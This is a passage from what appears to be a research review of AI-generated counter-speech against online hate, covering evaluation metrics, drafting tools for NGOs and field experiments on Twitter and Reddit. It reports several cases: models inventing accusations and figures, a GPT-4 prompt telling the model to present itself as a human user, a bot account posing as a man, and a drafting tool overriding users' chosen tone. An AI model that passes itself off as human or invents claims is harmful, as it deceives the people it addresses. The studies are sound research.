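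| What the model received | English | Spanish | Italian | Times preferred (of 225) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 3.89 | 3.57 | 3.82 | 11 |
| Comment and implied stereotype | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.56 | 10 |
| Comment and labels | 4.53 | 4.43 | 4.21 | 71 |
| All three | 4.63 | 4.34 | 4.68 | 133 |

The labels made a large difference, but stating the stereotype on its own made no real difference, and ratings fell slightly in English and Italian. This is surprising at first, since the sentence seems more informative than the labels. Perhaps the model could already infer the stereotype, while the labels specified which kind of argument to make.

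In one less encouraging published example, a commenter uses an obscene insult for any woman who wants an abortion. The model wrote about 80 words on dignity and choice when given only the comment. When also given the stereotype and labels, it wrote roughly twice as much and began by denying that such a woman is "morally weak" or a "criminal". The commenter hadn't mentioned crime, so the word probably came from the label "moral and criminal threat", and the reply introduced a new accusation and then rejected it. It also used another insult for these women that wasn't in the comment. Anyone who shares Lepoutre's worry about repeating a slander will find this reply worse than the generic one, but Damo and colleagues present it as an improvement.

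People also supplied the labels in this experiment, but a live system would have to predict them. Three human annotators agreed only moderately on whether a comment contained a stereotype at all (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54 to 0.68).

### Replies tailored to the person and the thread

A person who answers a comment usually knows what came before it and may know who wrote it. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) gave a model this kind of information in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. They generated replies to 128 toxic comments from five political forums on Reddit, using 36 versions of a Llama 2 system. Some versions received up to two earlier messages in the thread, some received ten of the commenter's past posts or a summary of twenty, and some had extra training on counter-speech or on ordinary Reddit conversations.

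Almost 4,800 crowd workers rated replies from seven of the versions. The model that was given the thread and the user's past posts, but no extra training, did best. Raters who saw only the comment and the reply found its replies more adequate than the plain model's and more likely to persuade the commenter to be civil. When another group of raters also saw the context, most of the gains were too small to be significant. Tailoring therefore helped a little, but hardly enough to justify collecting people's old posts in order to influence them.

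The versions with extra training did clearly worse than the plain model on everything except sounding human. To find out why, Cima and colleagues checked whether each reply contained any sign of moderation, such as a request to the commenter or an appeal to a norm. When the version trained on both counter-narratives and Reddit conversations was given the thread and past posts, 91% of its replies had no such sign. Every reply from the plain model had one when it was given the same context. The trained version's replies were also much shorter, and 41% were cut off, under about ten words, or copied from the comment.

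This disagreement is partly about the purpose of a reply. The counter-narratives in the training data rebut a claim without addressing the person who made it, so a model that learned from them would fail the test for moderation even when it rebutted the claim well. For example, "Most people who came here from Northland have jobs" contains no request and no appeal to a norm. Most of the 128 comments were also obscene or insulting, and a call for civility suits those better than a statistic. By contrast, Hong and colleagues' judges read replies to hate speech, and they preferred a model trained on CONAN.

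### Measuring the quality of a reply

The easiest measures to run count the words that a generated reply shares with one written by a person. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, which researchers borrowed from translation and summarising, all work roughly this way. They suit counter-narratives less well than translation, because two good answers to a hateful comment may be worded completely differently, while good translations of the same sentence tend to look alike.

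Suppose the human reply is "Most people who came here from Northland have jobs." The sentence "Most people who came here from Northland have no jobs" means the opposite, yet nine of its ten words appear in the reply. "The majority of Northlanders in town are employed" makes the same point as the reply but shares no words with it. Any measure based on shared words would score the false sentence higher.

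A model can get a high BLEU score by reciting its training data. In the experiment by Tekiroğlu and colleagues, the model that mostly did this scored 0.57, while GPT-2, which wrote new replies, scored 0.32. Reciting raised the score because some of the test replies were also in the training data. BERTScore compares embeddings instead of exact words, but a reply still scores higher when it resembles one particular reference reply. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, BERTScore was usually highest for the replies written from the comment alone, which human raters seldom preferred. Cima and colleagues ranked their seven versions by automatic measures and by human ratings, and the two rankings were either unrelated or negatively correlated. The correlation between BERTScore and the ratings of people who saw the context was -0.71.

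Researchers now often use language models to grade the replies. The models don't need a human-written reply for comparison, and they can follow an instruction such as "rate how directly this answers the comment". In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, both the models' scores and people's scores indicated that the labels helped. The models gave higher scores, however. Ministral's English replies to the comment without labels averaged 4.56 from the models and 3.89 from people, though these averages aren't strictly comparable because the models graded all the replies and people graded only a sample. Two of the three grading models had also written some of the replies. Averaging the three models' scores reduces any bias toward their own replies but doesn't remove it.

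Researchers usually judge counter-narratives by human ratings, but the names of these ratings can mislead. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo and colleagues define factuality as the number of specific facts a reply provides, so a reply with three invented statistics would score well. Specificity means that a reply addresses the topic, the group and the claim, which a false reply can also do. Neither rating would have caught the invented claims that Lisker and colleagues found, because raters would have had to look up each claim, and few have the time.

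Ratings also depend on who gives them. The raters in *Deconstructing Stereotypes* were nine people in their twenties with backgrounds in computing or communication. The much larger group in Cima and colleagues' study agreed very little about which replies were better, and older raters gave slightly lower scores. People disagree even about replies written by trained NGO staff, such as those in CONAN. Annotators in Chung and colleagues' study said they would definitely use a given CONAN reply 47% of the time if its writer shared their gender and 32% of the time if not.

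Ratings of this kind don't measure a reply's effect on hate. Raters who score persuasiveness are guessing how a stranger would react, and they see the reply in a survey instead of under their own comment with other people watching. Most of them also don't hold the view the reply argues against. A rater who already thinks well of people from Northland will find the employment figures convincing, but the person who wrote that Northlanders only come to live off taxes may not.

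## Drafting replies for people to edit and send

A program can find comments that may need an answer and draft a counter-narrative for each, leaving a person to decide whether to use the draft, edit it and post it. That person can catch a false accusation or an invented figure before posting the reply, and is responsible for what it says. How well this works depends on how long the checking takes and how carefully people do it.

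### A platform for NGO operators

Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2021, *Empowering NGOs in countering online hate messages*) built such a system for three NGOs in Britain, France and Italy that answer Islamophobic messages on Twitter. The operators who write the replies are mostly trained volunteers, and they usually work from fake profiles for their safety.

The monitoring half of the platform searched Twitter for about 20 keywords and hashtags in each language, such as #stopIslam, and used no classifier. Social scientists and NGO operators had picked the terms. Operators could read the newest tweets containing a term, see which other hashtags appeared alongside it, or look back over earlier months. The platform marked days when a term's frequency was more than one standard deviation above its average, so that operators could connect the peak to an event. Some operators complained that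 the platform missed Islamophobic tweets that contained none of the listed terms.

It also mapped the accounts that spread these messages and ranked the best-connected ones. Chung and colleagues called this kind of monitoring highly sensitive and gave access to the tool only to operators working against hate speech.

A button next to each tweet opened the suggestion tool, and operators could also paste in a comment from another site. The tool looked up the four most similar entries in the CONAN collection and showed the replies NGO staff had written to them, above an empty box. An operator could edit one of the four or write a new reply, which the platform added to its database. Chung and colleagues chose not to generate text because they feared that operators would spend their time correcting bad sentences instead of thinking about the argument.

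They tested the platform with 112 operators, of whom 62 had the suggestion tool and 50 did not. Both groups liked the platform, and the group with the tool rated it slightly higher on most measures. That group gave the tool itself an average rating of 6.85 out of 10. Some said its suggestions should serve as templates and not be posted word for word.

| Average minutes per reply | Britain | France | Italy |
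|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch without the tool (estimate) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Editing a suggestion | 4.95 | 2.13 | 4.30 |
| Writing a new reply after seeing the suggestions | 4.21 | 3.62 | 4.98 |

Operators edited 999 suggestions and wrote 335 new replies. Editing appeared to save three to six minutes per reply, compared with eight minutes for writing one without the tool. The eight-minute figure comes from separate sessions, though, because operators without the tool didn't have to write any replies during the test. New replies also took only about half of the eight minutes, even though their writers had turned down all four suggestions. Reading the suggestions may have given them ideas, or they may have just written faster that day. If they just wrote faster, editing saved about a minute and a half in France and 40 seconds in Italy, and in Britain it took longer than writing a new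 reply. The British group included some professionals and had more training than the others, so a tool like this may help beginners most.

Nobody rated the finished replies, so the test doesn't show whether the faster ones were as good.

### Experts revising a language model's drafts

When a language model writes the draft, the reviewer has to check its facts as well as its tone. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, gave this job to 11 fact-checkers and 12 NGO operators. The researchers first wrote 108 comments that each combined a stereotype with a false or misleading claim. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, then drafted three replies of two sentences to each comment:

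- one from a fact-checking article, following fact-checkers' guidelines, which call for precise and unemotional language;
- one from NGO reports that rebut common myths, following NGO guidelines, which call for kindness, support for the target and empathy with the fears behind the comment;
- one from both kinds of document, following a mixture of the two sets of guidelines.

Each of the 324 drafts went to one expert, who checked it against the documents, edited it if necessary and marked the passages that supported it. The experts left about 40% of the drafts unchanged, and Martone and colleagues call these adequate. The figure depends heavily on who was reading, since fact-checkers changed 44% of the mixed drafts they saw and NGO operators changed 68% of theirs.

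One comment claimed that even Barack Obama thought it unfair to let people pour into the country unchecked. The draft reply said that Obama had expressed concerns about immigration, and ended with a sentence about recognising what immigrants contribute. The fact-checker added that Obama said this in 2005, as a senator, and cut the last sentence because it went beyond checking the claim, though an NGO operator might well have kept it.

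To test whether the edits helped, six judges compared drafts with their edited versions, using only drafts that the experts had changed a lot. In 99 comparisons, they preferred the edited version 68 times for following the guidelines, 64 times for being precise and complete, and 63 times for sounding natural. The edits improved the drafts on average, but the judges preferred the model's version about a third of the time. The judges also agreed with each other very little, and on naturalness they agreed no more than they would by chance.

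The edited replies were easier to read, mainly because the experts split up long sentences. NGO operators also tended to delete "it's important to recognize", a phrase the model used often. Fact-checkers more often left it in the mixed drafts, probably because they had seen it less in their other drafts. Stock phrases like this become a problem only when the same readers see them repeatedly.

Next, 37 people recruited online rated the edited replies from a bystander's point of view, on a five-point scale from "no attempt made" to "very good".

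| Guidelines and documents | Correcting the facts | Challenging the stereotype | Promoting empathy | Discouraging agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' | 3.37 | 2.57 | 1.96 | 2.88 |
| NGOs' | 2.43 | 2.94 | 2.96 | 2.71 |
| Both | 3.46 | 3.22 | 2.91 | 3.13 |

The mixed replies ranked first or close to first on every measure. This may be because the model had two documents to draw on, not because the mixed guidelines were better. The last column records only the raters' guesses about other readers. Martone and colleagues conclude that the mixed replies discourage agreement more than the fact-checkers' replies do, but the significance test they report for that column compares the mixed replies with the NGO replies.

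Martone's experts needed 44 hours in total, or about eight minutes per draft, which is as long as Chung and colleagues estimated for writing a reply from scratch. The comparison is rough, because the experts also had to mark their evidence, which an operator answering comments wouldn't always do. But checking a claim against a document takes time no matter who wrote it, so a tool that drafts informed replies may save little of that time.

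Drafting help can slow people down. In a study by Schmidt and Koch (2026), *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, ten people answered three hateful comments unaided, then the same three with a browser tool that asked for their own ideas and offered three drafts to edit. The average time per reply rose from 2.52 to 3.88 minutes with the tool, even though they had already answered each comment once. The sample was tiny, but nine of the ten took longer.

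### What people who reply want from software

A drafting tool will bring in new counter-speakers only if it removes whatever was stopping them from replying. For *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (2024), Mun, Buerger and colleagues surveyed 342 social media users, nearly all American, and interviewed ten experienced activists. Of the survey respondents who had seen hate speech, 73% said they had sometimes stayed silent because they didn't think a reply would have an impact. Fear of angry or threatening responses was the next most common reason, at 31%. Only 22% said they hadn't known what to say, and 21% said they hadn't had time.

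Drafting software mainly helps with those last two problems. It can't show people that replying works or protect someone who posts under their own name. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a randomised experiment in which 550 people answered posts sceptical of vaccines, either alone or with one of three AI writing tools. People with a tool rated their own replies as more effective (about 6.1 out of 7, against 5.7 without one), but they felt that the tone was less their own and were no more willing to post the result. Vaccine posts aren't hate speech, and answering hate probably feels riskier, so it would be surprising if a drafting tool did more to make people willing to post replies to it.

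Ping, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the Counter*, surveyed 458 Americans and found that women and younger people worried more about exposure and retaliation. People who had been targets of hate speech replied to it more often than others, but were less willing to use AI help. Those who doubted their own skill were more willing. A drafting tool may therefore appeal more to people who rarely reply than to those who already reply often.

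When Mun and colleagues asked which tools would be useful, the most common choice, at 58%, was one that suggests relevant facts. The activists were interested in software that finds hate speech, since one of them spent up to two hours looking for good places to intervene, but they wanted full control of every later step. Ordinary users were more open to full automation.

Both groups worried about authenticity. One activist said that a reply loses all credibility if people find out that a bot wrote it. Another compared automated replies to online petitions, which had become so common that signing one let people feel they had done their part.

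People who make a living from an online audience have more to lose from a badly worded reply. In *Empowering Creators in the Fight Against Online Hate*, Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) described three imaginary tools to 15 creators on Chinese platforms: an AI that replies by itself, one that helps the creator write, and one that invites bystanders to step in. The creators generally preferred the writing assistant because it let them control their own voice. They found the independent AI strange and thought it might provoke people further. "Who wants to be 'educated'? Especially by a machine," one said. The creators also worried that inviting bystanders could set off a pile-on.

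The creators had doubts about the assistant too. One pointed out that creators would still have to deal with every comment by hand. Another expected to get drawn into long exchanges, because people who work on a reply want to see whether it succeeds. A third didn't want suggestions to appear inside the comment box, where they might displace the creator's own words. None of the creators had used the tools, so these are first reactions to a description.

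People seem to feel that a reply is theirs when they supply the idea, even if software writes the sentences. One of Schmidt and Koch's participants felt fully responsible for a reply for this reason. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) describes CounterQuill, a tool that teaches users about counter-speech and has them brainstorm ideas before they write with the AI.

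The software's defaults can still override the user. Schmidt and Koch instructed their model to put its own guidelines, including empathy, above the user's input. Participants who asked for sarcasm or plain judgement often got sympathy for the attacker instead. One participant objected to the stock phrase "I understand where you're coming from" because they did not understand at all. The phrase is also out of place in a draft written for someone who belongs to the group under attack.

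### Which errors a reviewer catches

A reviewer can easily see some errors in the draft itself, such as an insult, a sermon or a missed point, and can drop the reply if the comment turns out to be harmless. With the source document open, a careful reviewer can also catch a wrong date or a quotation taken out of context, as the fact-checker did with Obama.

Other errors don't show up in either place. The document may be out of date, or the search may have missed a better one. A sarcastic comment may look sincere without the rest of the thread. A reviewer who doesn't know that a group has reclaimed a slur may approve a reply that scolds one of its members. Reviewers also can't do anything about hateful comments that the detector didn't flag.

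It is also unclear how many of the visible errors people catch in practice. Measuring that would require planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many got through, which none of these studies did. The 40% of drafts that Martone's experts left alone may include some with mistakes they missed, since only one person read each draft. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain something invented, the rate that Lisker and colleagues found for replies to conspiracy theories, and that reviewers catch four out of five of these. Reviewers would then approve and send 20 drafts with invented material out of every 1,000.

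Reviewers may also get less careful as drafts get better, because checking feels pointless when the last thirty were fine. One of Mun's survey respondents liked the idea of AI help partly because they could blame the AI if something went wrong, and someone who thinks that way is unlikely to check carefully. Chung and colleagues noted that operators who had seen the suggestions were likely to write along the same lines even when they wrote their own replies.

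### How far review can scale

Reading limits the system as much as writing does. In the Twitter data described earlier, finding about 1,450 hateful tweets in a million meant reading 32,000. At ten seconds per tweet, the reading would take 89 hours. Editing 1,450 drafts would take 51 hours at the French operators' pace, or 193 hours at the pace of Martone's experts. Better drafts reduce only the editing time. These hours also cover only a million tweets, about a fiftieth of what people posted in English that day.

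People who edit replies faster also see more hate in an hour. Someone who spends eight minutes on each reply handles seven or eight hateful comments an hour, while someone who spends 2.13 minutes handles 28. Chung and colleagues hoped that partial automation would ease the emotional burden on operators, but they didn't measure whether it did. Mun and colleagues warn that easier replying could expose people to more harmful content. An NGO could avoid this by letting operators finish early, but then the tool would no longer increase the number of replies.

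People can also save labour by checking one reply thoroughly and sending it many times. The amount of checking then hardly grows with the number of comments, but the reply can't address the specific claims in each comment.

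## Field experiments with replies written in advance

A fixed reply is easier to test than a tailored one, because everyone in a group gets the same message. Several research teams have sent such replies to people who had just posted abuse on Twitter or Reddit. Most chose at random who would get a reply, then compared what the two groups posted over the following weeks. The difference estimates the part of b, the benefit of a reply in the earlier rule, that comes from changing the author's behaviour.

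The messages are mostly short appeals or reprimands. They rarely state facts about the targeted group or rebut what the author wrote, so they are counter-speech but only loosely counter-narratives.

### Varying the sender

In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2016) studied white men who had directed an anti-black slur at other Twitter users. In August and September 2015 he searched for tweets containing the slur and kept users who had offensive words in at least 3% of their tweets. He also read their conversations to exclude friends who were joking. He had planned a similar experiment on misogynist abuse, but dropped it because too many people used the search terms affectionately.

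Munger randomly assigned 242 men to a control group or one of four treatment groups. Each treated man got the same reply, which reminded him that "there are real people who are hurt" by such language. The reply came from an account with a cartoon portrait of either a black or a white man. Some of the accounts had over 500 followers, which Munger had bought, and the others had at most ten.

Only the white accounts with many followers produced a significant drop in use of the slur. In the first week, the men they answered used it 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group, after adjustment for earlier use. The difference was 0.16 a day over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and was no longer significant after two months. Munger estimates that the 50 men in this group used the slur 186 fewer times in the month, or about 3.7 times each. The other accounts also had estimated reductions, but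 these were not statistically significant. Munger compares each group with the controls rather than with each other, so his analysis is weaker evidence that one kind of sender did better than another.

Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, replies from a black account with few followers backfired, and the men who received them used the slur 0.28 more times a day in the first week. This comparison probably involved fewer than 20 men per group, and Munger had expected men who showed their identity to respond better, so the result suggests a risk but does not firmly establish it.

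In *Don't @ Me*, Munger (2021) used the same approach on people arguing uncivilly about the 2016 US election. Messages with a moral appeal reduced incivility more than messages without one.

Siegel and Badaan (2020), in *#No2Sectarianism*, tested whether a reply's effect depends on who endorses it. In February 2018 they replied to users across the Arab world who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims. They randomly assigned 957 users to receive no reply or one of five messages. Two messages appealed to a shared Arab identity and two to a shared religious identity, and one message in each pair included an endorsement by elites. The fifth didn't mention identity.

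Only the endorsed religious message had a significant effect. The table compares it with no reply. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance, and an effect of about twice its standard error or more usually counts as significant.

| Days after the reply | Change in anti-Shia tweets per user | Standard error | Change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.95 | 0.24 | −0.95 |
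| 2–7 | −1.63 | 0.58 | −0.27 |
| 8–14 | −2.82 | 0.82 | −0.40 |
| 15–30 | −6.41 | 1.87 | −0.40 |

These changes add up to almost 12 fewer tweets in 30 days, more than the 10.6 the average user had posted in the previous 30 days. This is possible because the reduction is measured against the control group, which posted about 3.4 more tweets than before, so the treated group's own count fell by roughly eight. The averages are sensitive to a few people, since half of the users had posted three such tweets or fewer and one had posted 350. But a model better suited to such skewed counts implies a reduction of about 75% in days 15 to 30, so extreme users probably don't explain the whole effect. The estimated reduction for that period also stayed between 5.7 and 7.1 tweets when Siegel and Badaan left out each treatment date in turn.

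They found no significant effect in the first two weeks among users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq, and suggest that criticism on Twitter may not be enough where people live with sectarian violence, though they note that this group was small. By days 15 to 30, the estimated fall in this group was 6.2 tweets, close to the 6.7 for users in the Gulf, so the data give little reason to think the reply worked less well in war zones.

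### Varying the message

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, kept the sender neutral and varied the text. Between November 2020 and January 2021, they searched English-language tweets for slurs and xenophobic terms, and then read the results to find those attacking immigrants or minorities. They randomly assigned 40% of the authors to get no reply and 20% to each of three messages, which they sent within 24 hours:

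- an appeal to empathy, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this";
- a warning that the author's friends and family could see the tweet;
- a humorous picture of an animal, with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting".

The analysis covered 1,350 users. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect, but empathy had small effects on three of the six outcomes. Hangartner and colleagues report these effects both in standard deviations, a measure of how widely users differ, and in ordinary units.

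| Empathy compared with no reply | Standard deviations | Ordinary units | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author deleted the original tweet | +0.21 | 8.4 percentage points more | 0.009 | 0.053 |
| New xenophobic tweets in four weeks | −0.10 | 1.3 fewer | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| All new tweets in four weeks | −0.13 | 91.6 fewer | 0.039 | 0.112 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the message had no effect. The adjusted p-values account for testing several outcomes, any of which could look significant by chance. None is below the usual threshold of 0.05. In a joint test across four of the outcomes, the empathy message had a significant effect (p = 0.017), but the other two messages did not.

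The result is uncertain. If 0.10 standard deviations is 1.3 tweets, one standard deviation is about 13 tweets. The standard error of 0.054 is then 0.7 tweets, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 fewer xenophobic tweets per user to 0.1 more. *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, the Immigration Policy Lab's summary of the study, puts the reduction at about a third. This implies that users who got no reply posted around four xenophobic tweets in four weeks, while those who got the empathy message posted between two and three.

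The outcome that Hangartner and colleagues had specified in advance, the share of users' tweets that were xenophobic, didn't change significantly. They added separate counts of xenophobic tweets and all tweets later as an exploratory analysis. Xenophobic tweets made up only about 1.4% of the reduction in all tweets (1.3 of 91.6), so the message may have made people tweet less about everything. Hangartner and colleagues recommend that future studies look for such "chilling" effects.

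Several of the same researchers ran a larger experiment a year later. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate speech* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,102 Twitter users, most of them probably American, who had posted xenophobic tweets. The researchers sent no reply to 30% of the users and sent each of four messages to 17.5%. The first message asked users to imagine belonging to the group their tweet targeted and reading the tweet. The second asked them to remember the last time someone had attacked them on Twitter, and compared that with how the group must feel. In the third, the sender mentioned a friend or colleague from the group whom such tweets hurt. The fourth only expressed disapproval.

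| Outcome | No reply | Disapproval | Three perspective messages | p, perspective against no reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% | 0.003 |
| Xenophobic share of tweets in the next four weeks | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.178 |
| Likes for the original tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.040 |
| Retweets of the original tweet | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.282 |

Only the effect on deletion remained significant after adjusting for multiple tests. The three perspective messages didn't differ significantly from one another, although the one about the author's own experience did slightly better on several outcomes. There was little sign that authors tweeted less overall, so the apparent silencing effect seen in the earlier experiment didn't recur.

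The drop in likes suggests that a reply can discourage other users from endorsing a hateful tweet. Deletions account for some of the drop, because Gennaro and colleagues counted a deleted tweet as having no likes. But the perspective messages raised the deletion rate by only 3.6 percentage points, and the control tweets that stayed up averaged about 2.1 likes. The extra deletions would therefore explain only about 0.07 of the 1.06-like drop, unless users mostly deleted their most popular tweets. The adjusted p-value for likes is 0.080, so the drop could plausibly be due to chance.

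Gennaro and colleagues classified 418 answers to their messages, and only 13 were apologetic. In 180, the user repeated the hateful point or attacked the account that had replied. The other 225 were neutral.

### A bot that answered personal attacks

In *Artificial intelligence against hate* (2021), Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues used a bot to detect personal attacks and reply to them. The bot monitored two Reddit forums, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, for about six months and answered each attack it detected after three to six minutes. Personal attacks are abusive but often aren't hate speech.

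The bot posed as a man, using an account with an existing history that the researchers had bought. One of them posted from it every day on subjects such as jazz albums and octopus behavior. The bot assembled its replies from interchangeable phrases written in advance, so the wording varied but wasn't tailored to the post it was answering. Some replies expressed disapproval, some appealed to a general norm such as respect, and some asked for empathy with the person under attack.

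The outcome was the share of a user's comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after the reply.

| Message | Users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| General norm | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| No reply | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

The reductions amount to five to seven fewer attacks per 1,000 comments. All three differed significantly from the change in the control group, but not from one another, so the study doesn't support the special role of empathy that Hangartner and colleagues propose.

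Bilewicz and colleagues call the study quasi-experimental because they didn't randomly assign users to receive a reply or no reply. They randomised only the combination of phrases in each reply and the date that divided "before" from "after" for each control user. The control users came from other forums, so a change in the two monitored forums, such as stricter moderators, could be mistaken for an effect of the bot.

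The choice of dates also biases the comparison. Every treated user's "before" period ended with the attack that triggered the reply, while a control user's ended at a random moment. For someone who posts 150 comments in 60 days, that one attack is 0.67% of the total, about as large as the reported drop. Control users also had to have at least one earlier attack, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

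The study also included only users who commented at least as often after the reply as before. This prevents a fall in activity from being counted as a fall in aggression, but it leaves out anyone whom the reply silenced or drove away. Four of the seven researchers worked for Samurai Labs, which owns the detector. The detector's precision was over 93% on comments from these forums, so the bot probably scolded few people by mistake.

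### What the outcomes measure

Deletion is easy to measure and clearly good for anyone who would have seen the tweet later, but few people delete a tweet in response to a reply. By the 2021 estimate, one additional deletion takes about 12 empathy messages, and by the 2025 estimate, about 28 perspective messages. A platform can also delete the tweet itself. Deletion by its author would be worth more if it reflected a change of mind, but the author may only have wanted to end an argument or avoid embarrassment. In both experiments, the clearest effect was on deletion, while the effects on later tweets were uncertain.

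Counts of later abuse depend on how researchers detect it. Munger counted uses of one slur, and Siegel and Badaan counted tweets containing slurs against Shia Muslims. Gennaro and colleagues counted a tweet as xenophobic if it contained a word from their list and Perspective rated it at least 50% likely to be severely toxic. All of these measures miss hate expressed in polite language.

Even errors that affect both groups equally make an effect look smaller. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate π, as in the precision formula, the share of posts that a classifier flags is

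rπ + f(1 − π)

A change in π changes the flagged share by (r − f) times as much. Suppose r is 60%, f is 0.2%, and replies reduce the true share from 0.6% to 0.4%. The flagged share then falls from about 0.56% to 0.44%, a reduction of about a fifth, although the true share fell by a third.

The error can also go the other way if a reply changes how people write. Suppose authors keep posting the same amount of hate but avoid slurs, and the classifier's recall on their posts falls from 60% to 40%. The flagged share again falls from 0.56% to 0.44%. Such a shift is quite likely because most of these replies objected to the author's language. Fewer slurs may still benefit the people who would have read them, but that isn't the same as less hostility. Human readers could help distinguish the two by reading a sample of later posts without knowing who had received a reply.

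People who disappear from the data are another source of error. Hangartner and colleagues lost 230 accounts that went private or were suspended by Twitter. Gennaro and colleagues lost 339 of 2,441 accounts, including 253 that were suspended. Suspended users may be among the most hateful, so the results may not apply to them. Losses were similar across nearly all groups in both studies, which makes serious bias less likely. It's still possible, because a reply could change which people leave without changing how many do.

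Munger counted users who left as no longer using the slur, which could exaggerate a reply's effect if it drove people away. But 18% of the men in his most successful group posted little or nothing afterwards, compared with 16% of the controls. When he assumed instead that those who left had kept using the slur at their old rate, the estimates shrank only slightly. Siegel and Badaan lost 162 of their 957 users by the end of the month. Their estimate for days 15 to 30 fell from 6.4 tweets to 5.2 when they counted missing users as posting none.

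None of the experiments followed authors for more than about two months, and most stopped after a month. The effect Munger found had faded by the end of his two-month experiment. Each author generally received only one reply, so the results don't show whether reminders would make an effect last or just irritate people.

In all of these studies except the one on Reddit, people also checked the abuse before replying. They excluded jokes, sarcasm or quarrels between friends, so the results mostly concern explicit, sincere hate. A bot that replies to everything a classifier flags would reach many people these researchers excluded.

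### Why the true effects may be smaller

All five main experiments found at least one significant benefit, which is encouraging. But researchers and journals may be less likely to publish an experiment in which nothing worked, and five studies are too few for the usual statistical checks for missing results. Munger, Hangartner and Gennaro each registered their plans in advance, which makes it easier to see when a headline result wasn't the planned one.

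Descriptions of the results can also be more positive than the data. Derksen's conference abstract on the 2,102 authors reports a reduction in new xenophobic messages as a finding, but the published paper, on the same number of authors, describes that estimate as limited and not statistically significant.

*Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate*, a systematic review from 2022, compared two studies that measured how much hate speech people produced. One was about media campaigns, and the other was a forum experiment in which moderators deleted or replied to hostile comments. The review concludes that firm statements about types of intervention would need more varied research. Chung and colleagues also say in their 2023 review that researchers lack a systematic understanding of which kinds of counter-speech work best.

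Observational research points to a different strategy from the one that did best in the Twitter experiments. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed over 130,000 German Twitter discussions and found that the least hate followed when people stated a plain opinion without insults, even if they gave no facts. The researchers matched similar tweets to make the comparison fairer, but they couldn't randomise who replied, so calmer discussions may have attracted calmer replies.

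The best available benchmark for effect size is an advertising trial. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had engaged with ethnic hate. The 20-week campaign aimed a 42-second video at the treatment group, in which Nigerian celebrities promoted tolerance. It reduced hateful posts by 2.5% across everyone assigned to it, or an estimated 5.5% among those who saw an advert. About three quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months. But the adverts ran more than 900,000 times, or about 51 times for each person they reached, so the trial is weak evidence of how long the effect of a single reply would last.

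Total posting fell by 4.6%, at least as much as hateful posting did. The effect was clear only among users who had posted a below-average share of hate. In the experiment by Hangartner and colleagues, total posting also seemed to fall at least as much as hateful posting.

A personal reply might work better than an advert because it is harder to ignore, but 5.5% is far below the one-third reduction in the empathy experiment and the 75% implied by Siegel and Badaan's model. Small experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because only a large estimate can reach significance. With a standard error of 0.054, an estimate has to exceed 0.106 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.03, every significant estimate would be at least three and a half times the true effect.

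A simple experiment needs about 15.7 / d² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. For d = 0.1, that is about 1,570 people per group. Hangartner and colleagues compared 259 users who got the empathy message with 538 who got no reply. Adjusting for users' earlier behaviour made their estimates more precise, but the experiment was probably still too small to measure reliably an effect of the size they reported.

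## Field experiments with replies written by language models

Fixed replies don't address what the author wrote. A language model can answer the claims in each comment for a few cents, but only a field experiment can show whether authors and readers respond better to those answers. Two teams have run such experiments on Twitter (now X). One reported that the replies worked, and the other that they may backfire.

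### A disclosed bot in Poland

Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues built a system that answered Polish tweets attacking refugees from Ukraine (*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, 2023). They trained its detector, a simple classifier based on embeddings, on 632 tweets, 211 of them hateful. In their test, the detector had 100% precision and 64% recall. They ran it four times a day from 24 August to 19 September 2023, on tweets less than four hours old. It flagged 3,143 of 61,507 tweets, or about 5%.

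The researchers randomly assigned each flagged tweet to get a reply or not. For each reply, the system picked the three most relevant of 23 verified articles, on subjects such as refugees' benefits and taxes, and gave them to GPT-4 with two sample exchanges and a 200-character limit. The researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was a Polish Twitter user in their twenties, not a language model, but the profile of the account that posted the replies disclosed that it was a bot. Each reply cost about five cents.

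A human reviewer then had 45 minutes to approve or reject each draft. Reviewers rejected 406 of the 1,282 drafts, 238 of them because the tweet wasn't hateful. Precision was therefore about 81% in use, down from 100% in the test.

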